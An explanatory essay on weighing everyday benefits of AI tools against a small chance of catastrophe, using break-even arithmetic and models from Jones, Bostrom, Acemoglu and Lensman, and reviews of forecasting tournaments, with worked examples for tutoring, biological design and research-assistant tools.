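Anyone deciding how long to wait would want to know how fast safety research is progressing, but there seems to be no estimate of that comparable to METR's for capability. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capability research. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

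## How can everyday benefits be weighed against a small chance of catastrophe?

Suppose AI tools raise the value of the future by a share *g* but bring a chance *p* of losing all of it. If the future is worth 1 without the tools, it is worth 1 + *g* with them as long as nothing goes wrong. The tools are worth the risk when

(1 − p)(1 + g) > 1

so the gamble breaks even at

p = g ÷ (1 + g)

If the tools make the future 20 per cent better, they break even at a risk of catastrophe of about 17 per cent, but if they make it only 0.1 per cent better, they break even at about 0.1 per cent. The risk here is what the tools add, minus any risk they remove.

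Seventeen per cent is about one chance in six, the same as a round of Russian roulette. Few people would risk everyone's lives at those odds for a 20 per cent improvement, which is a reason to look carefully at what goes into *g*.

### Whose future counts?

Suppose the tools make life 20 per cent better for all people now alive, who have 40 years left on average. Without the tools, the same benefits would arrive 40 years later. If you count only people now alive, *g* is 20 per cent.

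Now suppose humanity would otherwise last another 8,000 years with a steady population, and you count everyone who lives in that time. The tools still improve only 40 of those years by 20 per cent. That is like adding 8 years to 8,000, so *g* is 0.1 per cent. A catastrophe would destroy all 8,000 years. If humanity would last a million years instead, *g* is less than one in 100,000.

The two ways of counting differ so much because the tools only make the benefits arrive sooner. If the tools improved every later generation's life by 20 per cent, and nothing else would have done so, *g* would be 20 per cent however long humanity lasted. Quicker programming and cheaper tutoring look more like benefits that people would get eventually. Someone who cares about distant generations should therefore accept very little risk to get these benefits sooner.

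The rule also assumes that a catastrophe destroys all of the future's value. If it destroys only a share *L*, the break-even point rises to *g* ÷ (*g* + *L*), which is 57 per cent when *g* is 20 per cent and *L* is 15 per cent. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on whether people could recover.

### How much is it worth to be richer?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk of extinction economic growth could justify. In his simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10 per cent a year. It is worth running for another year as long as

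yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly six. With a 1 per cent risk, the cost is 6 per cent and the benefit is 10 per cent, so people should use the AI. With a 2 per cent risk, the cost is 12 per cent and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but they show how much depends on a number that nobody knows.

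As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to extra consumption, so at some point they should stop risking catastrophe to consume more. That point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when γ is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2 and an eighth as much when it is 3.

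In Jones's model, with γ at 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

His second model has a single risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking:

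| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 2 or 3, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, and Americans are already fairly close to it. Even infinite wealth then justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a larger one because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life, as when someone risks death for a chance to live twice as long.

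AI that only assists people would probably justify much less risk than this. In RAND's model, Tool World grew only about 0.2 percentage points a year faster than a world without AI. With γ at 2, putting that into Jones's formula lowers the acceptable risk from 4.9 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Even in a less pessimistic model of tools, growth would be far below 10 per cent.

Optimists have a better case when they argue from medical benefits than from productivity. By the same formula, even tools that only lowered the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, and did nothing for growth, would justify a risk of about 0.5 per cent.

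### Surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, since everyone now alive will otherwise die. He estimates that if superintelligence cured ageing, people would live another 1,400 years on average, instead of 40. That makes *g* equal to 34 and the break-even risk 97 per cent. If people gained only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

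By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to that, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important. Jones sees a related problem in his own model, which counts a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, while many people feel that extinction is worse.

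Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive, and he warns that this can't settle which timing would be best overall. He notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's new paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

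Even so, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* often recommends some delay. If safety researchers can cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth each year, the paper puts the best wait at about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and more than nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who die in the meantime.

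The eight-month figure is probably too short. In the model, people have a constant chance of dying each year, and with 40 years left on average, that chance is one in 40, or 2.5 per cent. But Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With the lower death rate, the same calculation gives a recommended wait of several years instead of eight months.

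The 1,400 years come from superintelligence, not from today's AI tools. If these tools bring superintelligence closer, optimists can count some of that benefit in the tools' favour, but then they also have to count the risks of superintelligence.

### Adopting a technology gradually

Bostrom and Jones mostly treat the risk as something people know. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask what to do while people are still finding out. Their argument runs roughly like this:

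1. A new technology makes the economy grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses.
2. If disaster strikes, some industries that have adopted it can't go back.
3. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will be one.
4. So the least dangerous industries should adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as people become more confident that it is safe.

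In one model, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The model assumes that half the industries using the technology can't give it up, and that the damage is one to five times what they produce with it. Under these assumptions, it is best to take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere if it adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

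In this model, it is best to adopt a more capable technology more slowly, because it also does more damage when people misuse it. The faster growth it brings also makes the distant future richer, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of the total benefit.

Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that these timetables depend heavily on invented numbers. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not they use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, early experiments are more valuable. And AI keeps changing, so ten years without a disaster from today's tools would be weaker evidence about the tools in use by then than the model implies.

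The argument about incentives holds even without those numbers. A firm that adopts AI gets the profit but bears only part of the damage, so it will tend to adopt too soon. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing risky uses, or temporarily keeping AI out of the most dangerous industries while letting low-risk ones use it. The economist Gans argues that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. That approach works well for a faulty tutoring program, but like Aguirre's liability rules, it is of little use if a catastrophe leaves the firm unable to pay.

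### Does anyone know the risk?

All these calculations need a value for *p*, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound basis for one. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from earlier crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have a good physical theory and thousands of small impacts to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor describe forecasts of AI catastrophe as feelings dressed up as numbers, because there are no earlier AI catastrophes to count and no comparable theory to work from.

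In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to believe their estimate of a small chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who are perfect, except that one never gives any event less than a 1 per cent chance. That forecaster might overestimate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But such rare events hardly affect the total score, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better.

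They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development because of these numbers, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One objection is that this claim is uncertain too, because it is a judgement about the same unknown risk.

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow a tool. If it allows the tool, it is acting as if the risk were below the break-even point, and if it bans the tool, it is acting as if the risk were above. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord, a philosopher, counts it as a mistake to treat "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Treating it as proof of danger would be just as much of a mistake.

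Sometimes a very rough estimate is enough. The median estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent differ eightfold, but this changes the decision only when the break-even point lies between them. Both are well below a break-even point of 17 per cent, and both are above one of 0.1 per cent. However, these are estimates of the total risk from AI, and any one tool would add only part of it.

### How good are the forecasters?

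*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, rightly argues that putting numbers on beliefs shows who consistently predicts AI progress well. However, the 2022 tournament suggests that this practice doesn't help much with the risk of extinction.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

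The experts' better record on AI doesn't show that their higher estimate of extinction risk is right. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The institute found no meaningful link between how accurate people were on these questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

Forecasts of AI progress have continued to be too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent,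 and the best result was 40.7. The worst miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Faster progress makes both the benefits and the dangers arrive sooner, so these mistakes don't prove the risk is higher than people thought. But faster progress also leaves less time to learn from gradual adoption, and anyone who gave a low risk estimate because they expected slow progress should now raise it.

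### Why the two sides disagree

If optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about values, better evidence wouldn't do much to settle their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues looked for its source in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared guests who reached opposite conclusions about existential risk.

| Where the arguments part ways | Share of basic disagreements |
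|---|---|
| How one thing causes another | 40% |
| What will happen | 26% |
| What is true now | 19% |
| What is good or bad | 11% |

Yann LeCun thinks AI catastrophes are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence forever. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether people could recover from its failures.

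This is encouraging, because evidence can change people's minds about causes and forecasts. But podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and they leave much of their reasoning about values unsaid, so the language models had to infer more than 40 per cent of the premises about what is good or bad. Guests also rarely have to say how much risk they would accept for a given benefit, and the answer depends heavily on values. In Jones's model, changing γ from 1 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk from 35 per cent to 1.9 per cent, and whether to count future generations can matter even more.

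### Choosing between versions of a tool

People usually decide which AI tool to release, who may use it, how soon, and whether to keep the ability to withdraw it, rather than choosing between AI and no AI. A tool that passes the break-even test can still be the wrong choice if another tool, or a different way of releasing it, would be better.

Suppose an unrestricted tool would make the future 2 per cent better, with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. It passes, because the break-even point is just under 2 per cent. Now suppose a safety filter blocks a twentieth of the benefit and nine-tenths of the risk:

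| Version | Benefit (*g*) | Risk (*p*) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2% | 1% | 0.98% |
| Filtered | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

The filtered version is almost twice as good, so neither releasing the unrestricted tool nor banning it would be the best choice.

Keeping a decision reversible is also worth some sacrifice. A company can withdraw a tool that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. *Radical Optionality* describes a similar problem for governments, which may write bad rules if they act too early and lose their chance to act if they wait too long. It recommends building the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not one expects a catastrophe.

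### A tutor, a biology tool and a research assistant

The calculation looks very different for different tools:

| Tool | Main benefit | Most plausible route to catastrophe | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring system | Pupils learn more, at low cost | Many people lose the ability to check AI's work | Mostly, though slowly |
| Biological design tool | New medicines and vaccines | Someone designs a disease | Not after an outbreak, or once the tool is public |
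| AI research assistant | Faster research, on both safety and capability | Dangerous AI arrives before anyone can control it | Possibly not |

If tutoring systems made life 0.1 per cent better for people now alive, they would be worth a risk of catastrophe of up to one in 1,000. They seem unlikely to add that much risk, because the harm would have to spread through a whole generation without teachers or employers noticing. The ordinary harms to learning matter more, so schools should try the systems in a few classes first. Acemoglu and Lensman use chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a technology that people may be unable to withdraw even after they find that it harms learning.

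For the **biological design tool**, the number of users matters most, as in the earlier model of people able to cause mass harm. Suppose the tool would make the future 1 per cent better, and each user brings a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe. If 1,000 vetted laboratories could deliver nine-tenths of the benefit, the risk would be 0.01 per cent, far below the break-even point of about 0.9 per cent. Opening the tool to a million people would add the last tenth of the benefit but raise the risk to about 9.5 per cent. That would be too high even if the catastrophe destroyed only 15 per cent of the future's value, which would raise the break-even point to about 6 per cent.

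These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever a few users can deliver most of the benefit. Banning the tool altogether would be a mistake, because in Jones's model longer lives justify more risk than any other benefit. The case for wider access is stronger if new medicines depend on thousands of small laboratories that can't pass the vetting.

The hours an AI research assistant saves researchers are the least important part of the calculation. Suppose it brings superintelligence forward by a year, and superintelligence would cure ageing if it went well. That would save the roughly 0.8 per cent of people now alive who would otherwise die during the extra year of waiting, which would justify up to about 0.8 percentage points of extra risk of catastrophe. If you count everyone over the next 8,000 years, the same year would justify at most about one part in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage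 points, of extra risk.

An assistant that speeds up capability research more than safety research could easily add more risk than that. One that mainly helps safety researchers could reduce the risk, and would then be worth having by either way of counting. The decision therefore depends largely on who gets the assistant first and what they use it for.

The people who decide whether to take that risk may weigh it differently from the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could easily look like a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk. An ageing head of an AI company, for example, could gain centuries of life from superintelligence but would bear almost none of the loss to future generations.
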